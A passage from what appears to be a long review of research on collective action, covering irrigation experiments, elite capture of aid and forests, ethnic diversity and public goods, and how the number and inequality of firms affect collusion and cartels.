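Other groups instead had a rule that entitled each player to a fifth of the water, with a one in six chance of an inspection after each round. With the low fine, players caught taking too much only had to give back the excess, so cheating could never leave them worse off. Investment fell, and the last player still got just 2 units. With the high fine, players who were caught also lost another 6 units, but taking more than 1.2 units over the limit still left a player better off on average. The first player's take fell to 9.9 units, but the groups invested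 no more than before.

In Colombia and Thailand, groups voted on a rule for their last ten rounds. Of the 32 groups, 22 chose to take turns at being first, 7 chose equal quotas with inspections, and 3 chose a random order. Taking turns removed much of the reason for restraint. A player who was first in one round would be last in the next, so they took most of the water while they could. They also invested more when they were first, and the others invested less. Across all the groups, average earnings fell from 14.4 to 13.3, mainly because of the groups that took turns. But the rules did make earnings over the ten rounds more equal.

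### What happens when the tail stops paying

*Environmental variability and collective action* (Anderies, Janssen and colleagues, 2012) describes a laboratory game in which a canal wore out unless players kept repairing it. Twenty-one groups of five American students played the game and could exchange text messages for 40 seconds before each round. At first, the groups earned 75–79 tokens a round, between the 57.5 they would have earned from selfish play and the 97.8 from full cooperation. The two players furthest downstream invested less and earned less than the other three.

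After ten rounds, the experimenters made either the water supply or the wear on the canal unpredictable. Groups whose harvests had been more unequal before the change earned less after it. A Gini coefficient 0.1 higher was associated with about 6 fewer tokens a round, but this estimate is imprecise because it uses ten explanatory variables for only 21 groups.

In the group that did worst in those later rounds, the fourth player never invested. This player said they would be content to keep their 10 tokens, worth 50 cents, and use no water. The fifth player, who was getting no water either, complained more and more and sometimes invested nothing. By round 14 the canal could no longer carry any water. The others then invested more, but without the fourth player's tokens they never got it working again. In the group that did best, everyone soon agreed to invest 5 tokens each and to make sure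 the players downstream had a harvest too.

Upstream players who can talk to the others tend to restrain themselves, and downstream players respond by investing. This finding, from *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas* (Janssen, Anderies and Joshi, 2011), is the best tested. Jarke-Neuert (2023) independently repeated the experiment in a different laboratory, with more statistical power and a preregistered plan, and found a stronger version of the same pattern.

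Farmers in Punjab, Pakistan, behaved differently. *CPR Provision Close to the Social Optimum Despite Unequal Appropriation* reports that 176 of them played a version of the game in eight villages and invested close to the best possible amount, even without talking or any means of enforcement. Those at the tail earned less than those at the head but invested just as much, apparently because they thought it was right. This kept the canal in excellent condition, but it also meant that the tail-enders weren't using their only threat, which was to invest less.

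People on a real canal may also share a school, a road or a temple, where nobody has the advantage of being upstream. Janssen and Rollins (2012) built a computer model in which cooperation on unequal terms could evolve and last if the same people also regularly faced shared problems on equal terms. A head-ender who takes too much water may then suffer for it in dealings away from the canal.

### When leaders control the rules

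Local leaders may depend on their neighbours much less than head-enders do, especially if the money comes from outside. Since the 1990s, governments and aid donors have handed over many projects and forests to communities, hoping that villagers would know best what they needed. Critics warned of elite capture, in which locally powerful people take a disproportionate share of a collective programme's benefits.

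Platteau (2004), in *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development*, argued that donors make elite capture easier when they are in a hurry to spend. A donor who arrives in an unfamiliar village needs someone who can speak for the villagers, fill in the forms and call a meeting. That person is usually already powerful, and may be the only one who knows how much money the donor has sent. Villagers may also put up with the leader taking a lot of it. In one West African case Platteau describes, a donor discovered that the head of a village association had misused its funds, but the members stood by him because they reasoned that without him they would have got nothing.

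Platteau considered whether donors could discipline leaders by paying in two instalments and cancelling the second if they catch the leader stealing from the first. Suppose a grant is worth 100 and a leader can steal 80% of any payment. If the donor pays it all at once, the villagers get 20. Paying in two equal halves doesn't help, because stealing from the first half gains the leader 40 and risks losing no more than 40 from the second. But if the donor pays 20 first and 80 later, stealing from the first payment gains 16 and risks losing 64. A leader who cares only about money will then leave the first payment alone if the chance of being caught is above a quarter. The villagers get 36, made up of the whole first payment and 16 from the second.

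They would get more if the leader also hoped for another project afterwards. But a donor that has to spend its budget this year can't hold most of the money back. And the threat of losing one donor is weak if another is ready to fund the same leader. Platteau therefore thought donors would need to share information about leaders who cheated.

Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, asked whether local governments are easier to capture than national ones. In their model, informed voters judge parties by their policies, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending, which a wealthy interest group can pay for. Capture is worse where more voters are uninformed. Villagers may know less about politics than people in the capital, but a lot about their own headman. Village elections may also be less competitive, and the rich may be better organised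 there. Because these factors can have opposing effects, Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that the answer would vary from place to place.

### Who benefits from a community forest?

A leader can benefit from a forest without stealing anything. In *High Value Forests, Hidden Economies and Elite Capture*, Iversen, Chhetry and colleagues (2006) studied forest user groups in the Terai, the plains of southern Nepal, where timber is valuable. They drew attention to the hidden subsidies created when a group sells timber to its own members below the market price.

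Suppose a group sells its members 100 logs a year at 20 each, and each log is worth 60 in town. The discount is worth 4,000 in total. If the richest tenth of households buy half the logs because they are the ones building houses, they receive 2,000 of it. A household that can't afford a log even at the discounted price gets none of it. An auditor looking for missing money would find nothing wrong, because the accounts would balance and every member would have the same right to buy.

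Outside organisations can make elite capture more or less likely. Persha and Andersson (2014), in *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, compared forests in Bolivia, Kenya, Mexico and Uganda and found less capture where outside organisations had been involved with the local group. This fits Platteau's argument if those organisations stayed long enough to learn who was getting what. But organisations choose where they work and may prefer communities whose leaders are already fairly honest.

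### How much does capture cost?

Leaders also help their neighbours by persuading people to come to meetings, lending money until a grant arrives, and making rule-breakers pay their fines. In Baltistan, Khwaja found that projects were in better condition where a community leader had been involved. Keeping such people out of a project might therefore hurt the poor more than it helped them.

In *Community Driven Development, Collective Action and Elite Capture in Indonesia*, Dasgupta and Beard (2007) distinguished elites who control a project from elites who capture its benefits. In the urban communities they studied, some projects under elite control still delivered benefits to the poor, while the community that shared power most evenly gave the poor less. A handful of case studies can't show how often elite control leads to capture, but they show that counting the powerful people on a committee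 doesn't measure capture.

In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) experimentally varied how much influence local elites had over which households were chosen for an Indonesian aid programme. They also examined several existing programmes and found that, in some, relatives of formal leaders were more likely than other households to receive benefits. But they estimated that eliminating elite capture completely would raise the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1%.

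The effect can be this small if few payments are diverted and the leaders' relatives are not much richer than the intended recipients. Suppose that 3 payments out of 100 go to relatives who spend 30% more than the intended recipients, and that a given sum is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. Each diverted payment then does 77% as much good as it would have done for the intended recipient, and the programme loses 0.7% of its benefit. If the relatives spent four times as much as the intended recipients, it would lose 2.25%.

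This is good evidence that capture did little harm in those programmes. However, they paid fixed amounts to individual households, so a leader could favour relatives but could not easily pocket most of the budget. A leader can more easily steal a construction grant held in their own bank account, or valuable timber from a forest. We can't infer from the Indonesian estimate how much the poor lose in those cases.

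### Being needed and being watched

Road-building gives officials more to steal, and *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether audits reduce this theft. More than 600 Indonesian villages were each building a road with public money. In some villages, chosen at random, officials knew in advance that government auditors would certainly come, while elsewhere the chance was about 4%. Engineers estimated what each road had really cost, and the difference between this and the village's reported spending was counted as missing. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points.

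Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. A villager can ask questions at a meeting, but the officials know much more about what the road cost. The audits also made project leaders' relatives more likely to get jobs on the road. When stealing became riskier, leaders seem to have taken some of the benefit in a form that auditors were less likely to object to.

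In *The effect of information in a behavioral irrigation experiment* (2015), investment and water use were more unequal when players could see less of what the others were doing. Without that information, a farmer with a dry field at the end of the canal can't tell whether the river is low or someone upstream is taking too much, so they don't know whether to keep working.

Powerful people hold back when they depend on weaker people or when somebody can hold them to account. Farmers at the head of a canal share water if they need help with the headworks, and leaders pass on money if they would lose the next payment or their position by stealing it. Permanent headworks and hurried grants weaken these restraints, because they give powerful people what they want without requiring anything from their neighbours.

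## Do ethnic, cultural and ideological differences weaken cooperation?

Ethnically mixed communities often raise less money for shared goods than homogeneous ones, especially when neighbours have to persuade each other to pay. But this doesn't happen everywhere, and some of the apparent effect of diversity may come from discrimination or weak government.

### Spending in American cities

Researchers usually measure ethnic diversity as the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. If 80% of a town belongs to one group and 20% to another, that chance is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 1999) uses this index to compare the budgets of 1,020 American cities, 304 metropolitan areas and 1,386 counties, accounting for income, inequality, population, education and age.

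The average city had an index of 0.29. The table shows what the estimates imply for such a city, compared with a similar one where everybody belongs to the same group.

| Spending | Average city | Difference at average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 11% of budget | 2.4 points lower |
| Sewers and rubbish collection | 13% of budget | 2.3 points lower |
| Police | 16% of budget | 2.9 points higher |
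| Roads, per person | $81 | $11 lower |
| All spending, per person | $876 | $92 higher |

More diverse cities spent more in total but less on roads. In more diverse metropolitan areas and counties, education also received a smaller share of spending. Alesina and colleagues suspect that politicians who represent ethnic groups trade support for jobs and programmes that benefit their own voters, but they had no direct measure of this.

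They also give an example from Maryland. In 1978, after many middle-class Black families had moved to Prince George's County, its voters capped the property tax that paid for schools. Neighbouring Montgomery County, which had a much larger white majority, rejected such limits. Montgomery's residents were 47% richer, but the county collected 2.4 times as much local money per pupil.

### Schools and wells in Kenya

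Americans can choose where to live, so people who care about public services might avoid diverse cities. Such sorting is less of a problem in rural western Kenya, where ethnic groups settled the land in the 1800s and have mostly stayed put. In *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya*, Miguel and Gugerty (2004) studied 84 primary schools and 667 wells there. The government paid the teachers, but parents had to pay for desks, classrooms and most other supplies. Schools in areas of average diversity raised about 20% less per pupil than schools in completely homogeneous areas. Wells were 6 percentage points less likely to work, though this result was less robust.

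The shortfall in school funding came mainly from harambees, public events where people pledge money in front of their neighbours. Diversity had no clear effect on school fees, which parents pay to the headmaster. This suggests that social pressure was weaker in diverse areas, and school committee minutes support the idea. Committees in areas of average diversity threatened uncooperative parents 31% less often than those in homogeneous areas. They recorded about as many ordinary decisions, so poorer minute-keeping doesn't explain the difference. Ten of the 12 headmasters interviewed said they read out the names of late payers at meetings, and one said that parents who had paid "bully those who have not paid".

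The minutes can't show whether weak pressure caused the low funding, because a committee that doesn't plan to raise much money has less reason to threaten anybody. Also, one of Miguel and Gugerty's two measures of diversity was no longer linked to funding at a statistically significant level after they controlled for differences between administrative divisions.

### Why people might cooperate less across groups

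Groups may want different things. Groups that speak different languages may disagree about which language a school should teach in, and each will be less willing to pay for a school that uses the other's. People may also care less about a good if it mostly benefits another group.

People who agree about what they want may still find it hard to work together if they don't share a language or ways of doing things. They may also struggle to track down someone who hasn't paid if they don't know that person's friends or relatives.

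Finally, norms of reciprocity may apply only within a group. Suppose people expect members of their own group to return favours, and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't, but expect neither from outsiders. Each group could then cooperate well internally but fail to cooperate with other groups, even if the groups want the same things and don't dislike each other.

### The Kampala games

All these explanations predict that mixed communities will provide less, so it is hard to tell them apart by comparing communities. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) tested them separately with 300 people from a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda's capital. Residents there relied mostly on voluntary contributions for security, rubbish collection and the upkeep of storm drains.

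| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groups want different things | Survey about security, drains and rubbish | Little sign of differences between groups |
| People care more about their own group | Dividing money anonymously | No more for people of the same group |
| People of the same group work better together | Solving a jigsaw puzzle with a partner whose pieces they can't see | 48% success within groups, 38% across; could be chance |
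| People of the same group can find each other | Finding a stranger from a photograph, a name and a parish | 43% success within groups, 28% across |
| Norms of reciprocity stop at the group's edge | Dividing money when the recipients can see who is giving | Selfish players gave more to their own group |

In the survey, four of 54 comparisons between ethnic groups showed differences significant at the 10% level, while about five would be expected by chance. However, Habyarimana and colleagues chose the topics because they mattered to residents, not because they were divisive. The groups might have disagreed more about the language used in schools.

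In the last and most informative test, players divided 1,000 shillings, about a day's income, between themselves and two others. Habyarimana and colleagues classed 40% of players as egoists because they always kept as much as they could in a related game. When nobody could see who was giving, egoists gave no more to their own group than to others. When the recipients could see a picture of the giver, egoists gave about 36 shillings more to members of their own group. Egoists probably weren't fonder of their own group, because they would then have given its members more in secret too.

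Pairs also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player could keep a 1,000-shilling note or put it into a joint project that returned 750 shillings to each player. Overall, 56% cooperated. People were 18 percentage points more likely to cooperate with someone of their own group, and among egoists the difference was 29 points. Because players couldn't see each other's choices or play the same partner again, the difference seems to reflect expectations they had learned outside the laboratory.

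The norms and the ability to find people therefore remained plausible explanations after the tests, although the search for strangers involved only 148 people and its result was significant only at the 10% level. Habyarimana and colleagues could not rule out that players simply expected people of their own group to cooperate, without any fear of punishment. In that case, the problem between groups would be strategic uncertainty.

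People sometimes enforce norms across ethnic lines. In a field experiment in mixed German neighbourhoods, members of the native German majority did so more actively than others (Winter and Zhang, 2018, *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities*). A community may therefore have plenty of enforcement, with one group doing most of it.

### Forests, fisheries and caste

The evidence from commons is more mixed. In the Nepalese forest groups that Varughese and Ostrom studied, social differences predicted cooperation only weakly, as did differences in wealth. In *Sociocultural Heterogeneity and the Commons*, Ruttan (2006) used data on 40 fisheries and 54 irrigation cases to compare the theory that cultural differences reduce trust with the theory that they can encourage ambitious leaders to organise people. Ruttan (2008) wrote that research had still not settled how economic and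 cultural differences affect commons. The database Ruttan used is missing many observations, which makes moderate effects hard to detect.

The usual diversity index also ignores rank. A village divided equally between two castes scores 0.5 whether they have the same status or one can give the other orders. Waring (2011), in *Ethnic Forces in Collective Action*, studied a traditional irrigation system in the Palani Hills of Tamil Nadu. Diversity was associated with less cooperation, but caste hierarchy and one group's numerical dominance strongly affected how irrigation worked. The distribution of channels depended on wealth inequality, which group was dominant, and whether people were Dalits (members of castes that others once treated as untouchable).

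Experiments can separate the effects of rank from those of diversity by varying who plays with whom. In public goods games with Indian caste groups, *Ethnic dominance damages cooperation more than ethnic diversity* (2013) found that putting high- and low-ranking castes together reduced contributions much more than caste diversity did. People also cooperated conditionally only within their own caste, matching its members' contributions but not those of other castes. This is good evidence that inequality between ethnic groups can matter more than the number of groups. It also suggests that studies using only the diversity index may attribute the effects of discrimination to diversity.

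### Is diversity itself the cause?

Countries with more ethnic diversity tend to have fewer telephones, fewer paved roads and less schooling. But a historically weak state may explain both the diversity and the poor services, because a government that reaches every village can build roads and, over several generations, spread a common language. Comparisons within one small region are less open to this objection. The diverse and homogeneous areas that Miguel and Gugerty compared had the same national government and were similar on most measures of wealth and schooling.

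History can also affect how people treat outsiders. Chaudhary, Rubin and colleagues (2018), in *Culture and Colonial Legacy*, ran a public goods game in three small towns in Rajasthan. Until 1947, one was under British rule and the other two were under Indian princes. When people from different towns played together, those from the formerly British town were more cooperative. Only one town had been under British rule, so something else about it could explain the difference. If the difference is a legacy of colonial rule, an index based on today's population would miss it.

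The American results also look less secure when researchers follow the same places over time. Alesina and colleagues compared counties in 1960 and 1990, controlling for permanent differences between counties and for changes in income, education and other characteristics. They found almost no relationship between diversity and the share of spending on roads or education. This is a weak test, because the typical county's diversity index changed by only 0.04 in those 30 years, but it doesn't support the claim that rising diversity cuts these services.

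Later work on American cities and school districts, using data from 2000 to 2010, found that diversity increased some kinds of local spending and reduced others. *Ethnic Diversity and Public Goods Provision* explains this partly by people's reluctance to cut back much on local services when they become more expensive. Suppose disagreements raise the cost of maintaining a mile of road by 25%, and a city responds by maintaining 90 miles instead of 100. It still spends 12.5% more. Because spending can rise even when provision falls, budgets are an imperfect measure of cooperation.

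Ethnic loyalty can even improve provision. Munshi and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, argue that cooperation within an ethnic group helps it choose more able political representatives, but that they may disregard people outside the group. Whether a village gains overall depends on how much of what the representatives provide is useful to everyone.

### Disagreement over goals

People with different political views may distrust each other, as members of different ethnic groups sometimes do. They may also trust each other completely but want different things, which is the problem Alesina and colleagues' theory addresses. The theory does not include ethnicity, so it applies equally well to a council divided by ideology.

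In the model, voters first decide how much to spend and then what kind of good to buy. They value a good less the further it is from what they wanted. In one version, a voter who values the chosen good half as much as their ideal wants to spend a quarter as much on it.

Suppose a council of nine would spend 100 on transport if everyone wanted the same thing. If five want buses and four want roads, the five get their buses and vote to spend 100. Now suppose four want buses, four want roads and one wants a mixture halfway between. The mixture wins because each side prefers it to the other's favourite. But eight of the nine value it half as much as their own favourite, so they vote to spend 25. The council provides less even though nobody cheats or expects anyone else to cheat.

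In this model, a united majority therefore has no reason to cut spending, however much the minority disagrees. Yet 92% of the cities that Alesina and colleagues studied had a white majority. Unless white voters also disagreed among themselves, differences in what groups wanted can't alone explain why these cities spent less on roads as they became more diverse. People's reluctance to pay for goods that other groups would share fits this pattern better.

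Disagreement over goals also needs different remedies from distrust. A binding agreement can help everyone when people distrust one another, but if they want different things, they still have to decide whose choice it will enforce. They may have to compensate those who lose, or pay for two smaller projects. They may also agree if getting their own way isn't very important to them, as in Corazzini and colleagues' experiment.

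FAO's *Heterogeneity is not necessarily bad* similarly separates cultural differences from conflicting interests in commons, and argues that conflicting interests make it hard for users even to define a common objective. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, local fishers on part of Senegal's coast have clashed with fishers who migrated from the north. This could be because of their different origins or because both want the same fish.

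There is some evidence that political leanings don't explain the American results. When Alesina and colleagues controlled for the Democratic share of the presidential vote, the estimated effects of diversity hardly changed. But this share measures which way a county leans rather than how divided it is, since a county that votes 90% Democratic is as united as one that votes 90% Republican. A better test of political division would compare evenly split councils with lopsided ones, or have political opponents play the Kampala games.

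### What institutions can remove

An outside enforcer can remove the part of the effect that comes from doubting that members of another group will cooperate. In a second version of the Kampala prisoner's dilemma, a third player saw what the other two had done and could pay 500 shillings to take away a player's earnings. Cooperation rose from 56% to 62%, and people were no more likely to cooperate with their own group than with others.

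The gap may have closed partly because people cooperated less within their own group. If about a fifth of pairs came from the same group, as in the puzzle game, the published estimates imply that cooperation rose from about 52% to 62% across groups and fell from about 70% to 61% within them. This rough calculation suggests that enforcement may make up for a lack of goodwill between groups but also replace some of the goodwill within them.

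Kenya's national government reduced the damage by paying for most of what schools needed. Teachers' pay and benefits made up about 90% of spending on primary schools, and neither the number of pupils per teacher nor the teachers' education varied with local diversity. A 20% shortfall in local funding was therefore only about 2% of total spending, which may be one reason test scores were no lower in diverse areas.

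Governments may also be able to change how people see each other. In a nearby district of rural Tanzania, where the government had long promoted a shared national identity, diverse communities raised about as much for their schools as homogeneous communities did. But this comparison is between districts in two countries, and other differences between them might explain the result.

Experimental evidence indicates that contact between groups can help. Ideas for India describes a study in which people joined cricket leagues, some in mixed-caste teams and others in single-caste teams. Participants later made 55.4% of their trades with someone from another caste, compared with 49.1% for people who had not joined. The increase came largely from the mixed teams, so playing alongside people of other castes seems to have mattered more than playing against them. The study measured friendship and trade,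 but not willingness to help pay for a shared resource such as a well.

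## How do the number and inequality of firms affect collusion?

Firms that could all profit by keeping their prices high are tempted to free-ride, like villagers who share a forest. Their cooperation harms outsiders, because customers pay more. Collusion is still useful evidence about cooperation, because researchers can often count the firms and measure their sizes, and firms have far more at stake than players in a laboratory.

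A cartel is a group of firms that explicitly agree on prices or output. Firms can also collude tacitly, by keeping prices high or output low without an explicit agreement. Either way, they usually can't ask a court to punish a firm that cheats, so they have to deter cheating themselves.

### How patient firms have to be

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the basic condition for firms that set prices. Suppose several firms make the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. A monopolist would earn 100 a month. If *n* equal firms all charge the monopolist's price, each earns 100/*n*. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost 100, but the others respond with a price war that wipes out everyone's profits from then on. With a discount factor of δ, earning 100/*n* every month is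 worth 100/*n* ÷ (1 − δ) today. Firms therefore keep their prices high if

100/*n* ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.83 with six. Each extra firm makes collusion harder because the others have less to lose from a price war and more customers to gain by undercutting.

These requirements are less strict than they look. If firms discount the future only because of interest, six firms can collude at any interest rate up to 20% per period. If rivals notice a price cut within a month, the limit is 20% a month, a rate few firms ever pay. So in this theory, a group of six should fail to collude only if cheating stays hidden for a long time, the firms doubt that the market will last, or they don't trust each other enough to start.

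When market shares are unequal, the smallest firm is the most tempted to cheat. Suppose three firms have 60%, 30% and 10% of a market with a total profit of 100 a month. The smallest earns 10 a month by colluding but could take the whole 100 by cheating. It needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep colluding, while the others need only 0.7 and 0.4. Collusion among these three firms therefore requires as much patience as collusion among ten equal ones. The largest firm could make collusion easier by giving up some of its customers. Mason (2018), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, mentions that U.S. Steel let its smaller rivals increase their market share for decades.

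Ivaldi and colleagues warn that unequal market shares usually reflect differences in costs or products. Those differences may matter more than the shares themselves.

### Firms that can't supply the whole market

A small firm can't take every customer if its factory can serve only a tenth of them. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, accounted for such capacity limits and found that the largest firm, rather than a small one, can be the obstacle to collusion.

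Suppose the firms can together make 100 units a month at no cost, and customers want 90 units and will pay up to 1 for each. Firms with capacities of 60, 30 and 10 sell 54, 27 and 9 units while they collude. If the largest firm undercuts the others, it sells 60. In the price war that follows, its rivals can supply only 40 units, so it can still sell the other 50 at full price. It gains 6 this month and loses 4 in each later month, so undercutting is profitable unless its discount factor is at least 0.6. The price war is mild for the smaller firms too, because the largest has no reason to cut its price far.

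The table shows how dividing the same 100 units of capacity differently changes the minimum discount factor.

| Capacities | If any firm could supply everyone | If capacity limits what firms sell |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three equal firms | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Six equal firms | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 60, 30 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80, 10 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

In the last column, the requirement equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. Having more equal firms makes collusion easier, because any one firm's rivals can supply more of the market and start a harsher price war. This holds when total capacity is only a little above demand. When it is far above demand, Compte and colleagues find that inequality may help collusion. They assume that firms keep constant market shares, so a group using more complicated strategies might need less patience.

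Small firms become a problem again if firms can't see each other's prices. In the example, if the smallest firm secretly cuts its price and sells 10 units instead of 9, the largest firm's sales fall from 54 to 53.3, which it could easily blame on a slow month. If the middle firm cheats, the largest firm's sales fall to 51.4, which is easier to notice. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, show that when prices are hidden, firms may have to start price wars whenever sales are low, even if nobody has cheated. They also cite a 2005 model by Vasconcelos in which collusion is harder if the largest firm is larger or the smallest is smaller.

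Fonseca and Normann (2008) ran laboratory markets in which firms had limited capacity. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) reports that prices were highest with two equal firms, followed by two unequal firms, three equal firms and three unequal firms. So inequality lowered prices, as the theory predicts. But two firms colluded better than three, the opposite of what Compte and colleagues' thresholds suggest. A third firm seems to make collusion harder even when it should make price wars more effective.

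### Two are few and four are many

In most market experiments, each player chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) reviewed 19 earlier studies of markets with two to five equal firms, in which players could not communicate. On average, only pairs produced less than selfish firms would in a market of that size. In their own experiments, pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three produced about as much as selfish firms would, and groups of four or more never colluded.

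In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) reviewed earlier experiments and ran two new ones with 368 people. They found that collusion fell as the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. The difference between three and four firms, which earlier research had not established, appeared whether the firms were equal or unequal and whether players chose prices or output.

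More time to learn may not be enough for four firms to collude. In an experiment by Friedman and colleagues, groups of two and three slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated this with groups of two and four in *From Imitation to Collusion*. Three of the six pairs learned to keep output near the level that maximised their joint profit, but none of the six groups of four did so permanently. Members of the groups of four earned an average of 183 per round, compared with 392 for selfish firms and 613 under perfect collusion. However, the players did not know exactly how output affected profits, and they could see what the most profitable firm had produced. Copying that firm tends to raise everyone's output, so four firms that knew how output affected profits might do better.

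### Is it the number or the incentives?

In a standard market, adding firms also makes cheating more rewarding. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated this effect from that of group size itself in an experiment with 360 participants. In their adjusted markets, a firm's profit depended on its own output and the average output of its rivals, rather than their total, so group size did not change the rewards for colluding or cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas also relabelled the choices so that the collusive one was not a round number that people might pick anyway.

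The table shows average output divided by the selfish prediction. A figure below 1 indicates some collusion.

| Market | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.02 | – | 1.30 |
| Incentives held constant | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The number of firms affected collusion in the standard markets but not in the adjusted ones. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the effect in earlier experiments came from incentives or the salience of certain choices rather than from the number of firms itself.

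This conclusion may be too strong. Average output in the adjusted markets was close to the selfish prediction even in pairs, so there was little collusion for extra firms to disrupt. Pairs also made more very low and very high choices than larger groups did. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also kept incentives constant in their repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Group size mattered a lot in those games, except when players could cooperate partially, in which case they cooperated little anyway. Together, these experiments suggest that adding players reduces cooperation most when small groups would cooperate well.

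### The small firm that won't hold back

Mason compared 19 pairs of firms with equal costs to 25 pairs in which one firm had higher costs and was therefore smaller. The equal pairs cut their output further below the level predicted for selfish firms.

In the unequal pairs, selfish firms would have produced 36 and 24 units. Mason estimates that the larger firm settled at about 33.2 units and the smaller one at about 24.5, so total output fell by only 4%. Collusion is difficult partly because a large firm may need more than a proportional share to gain enough from it, while a small firm may consider even a proportional share unfair.

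OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, had similar trouble in 1982. Saudi Arabia, its largest producer, pumped 9% less than its quota, while Venezuela pumped 30% more than its quota and Iran pumped twice its quota. This is close to Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small, but a cartel of governments may have political aims as well as commercial ones.

### How long real cartels last

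Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of hundreds of cartels, which lasted about five years on average, though their durations varied widely. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted much longer. One cartel in sorbates, a type of food preservative, ran from 1979 to 1997.

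A cartel can do a lot of damage in five years. From 1992 to 1997, one fixed the price of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap. Two firms had about two thirds of the world market, and roughly five others had most of the rest. American and European authorities fined the members more than $600 million.

Many cartels have more members than we would expect from the theory. In three sets of American cases, the median cartel had between six and ten. Posner found that 52% of cartels with up to ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. There were only 28 larger cartels, so this difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that large cartels collapse sooner. But other studies found that cartels lasted longer in more concentrated industries, or when their members controlled more of the market.

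Long-lasting cartels aren't always successful, either. An American beer cartel with at least 550 members lasted nine years, but it had a price war in every year studied. It can also be hard to tell whether a price war is the end of a cartel or the punishment that keeps it going.

Large cartels often have help. Trade associations assisted 44% of the cartels in Posner's study, and in the 1990s cases, a trade association or a government played a key part in every cartel with more than about six members. Members of successful cartels also check each other's sales regularly, so they rarely need expensive price wars. Levenstein and Suslow found that entry by new firms and disagreements over how to adjust to changing conditions ended cartels more often than cheating did.

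### Why the cartels we see are not the easiest ones to sustain

Davies and Olczak compared 41 cartels that the European Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006 with mergers that the Commission thought might lead to tacit collusion. The Commission rarely worried about tacit collusion unless a merger would leave two large firms of similar size. But the cartels had a median of five members, and only five of the 41 had the structure that worried the Commission. In some of the others, one firm made about half the cartel's sales and its largest rival made far less. In many, no firm was dominant.

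One explanation is that two similar firms can often keep prices high without an explicit agreement, so they have little reason to risk a fine for making one. Garrod and Olczak (2016) model this idea in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited*. In their model, firms that collude tacitly can't be sure whether poor sales are due to weak demand or cheating, so they sometimes start price wars when no firm has cheated. Members of a cartel can avoid these price wars by sharing their sales figures, but they risk being fined.

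Suppose a cartel would earn a group of firms 100 a year through perfect collusion, but it can expect to pay 10 a year in fines, leaving 90. Two equal firms that can earn 95 through tacit collusion would be worse off forming a cartel. A more unequal group that can earn only 70 tacitly would be 20 better off. The unequal group is therefore more likely to form a cartel and end up in court, even though it finds collusion harder.

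Prosecutors may also find it harder to detect cartels with only a few members, which would make large cartels look more common than they are. But Garrod and Olczak point out that studies of legal cartels, which had no need to hide, don't fit the standard theory either. For example, Symeonidis found that legal cartels in Britain became more common as concentration rose, but less common in the most concentrated industries. Firms in those industries might have had less need for a cartel, or been too unequal to agree.

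Tacit collusion leaves no agreement for investigators to find, so there is little direct evidence of it. The Commission's merger decisions record its officials' fears but don't show what firms later did. Still, the explanation fits the laboratory evidence, in which pairs sometimes collude without talking and groups of four almost never do. It also means that we can't use a sample of prosecuted cartels to judge whether five firms cooperate as easily as two, because some of the most successful pairs may never appear in it.

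### Oil fields with several owners

When several firms drill into the same oil field, they share a true common-pool resource. Oil flows underground towards whichever well is pumping, so each firm has reason to drill extra wells and pump quickly before its neighbours get the oil. The solution is unitisation, in which one firm runs the whole field and the others receive agreed shares of the profit. This saves on drilling and can greatly increase the amount of oil the field eventually produces.

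*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports that, despite these gains, only 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's came from units that covered a whole reservoir in 1975. The hard part is agreeing on each firm's share. Cheating is an unlikely explanation, because once a single firm runs all the wells, the others can't secretly pump more.

Private information makes this harder. Suppose a field is worth 100 to its owners if they compete and 200 if they unitise. One firm believes that its land holds 20% of the oil, but the others think 10%. If they offer it 10% of the unit, it will get 20, which is no more than it expects to earn by pumping alone. It has no reason to sign, even though unitisation would double the field's value. The others can't simply accept its estimate, because any firm could make the same claim. *Imperfect Information,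 Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, a laboratory study of these negotiations, also suggests that imperfect information undermines such contracts.

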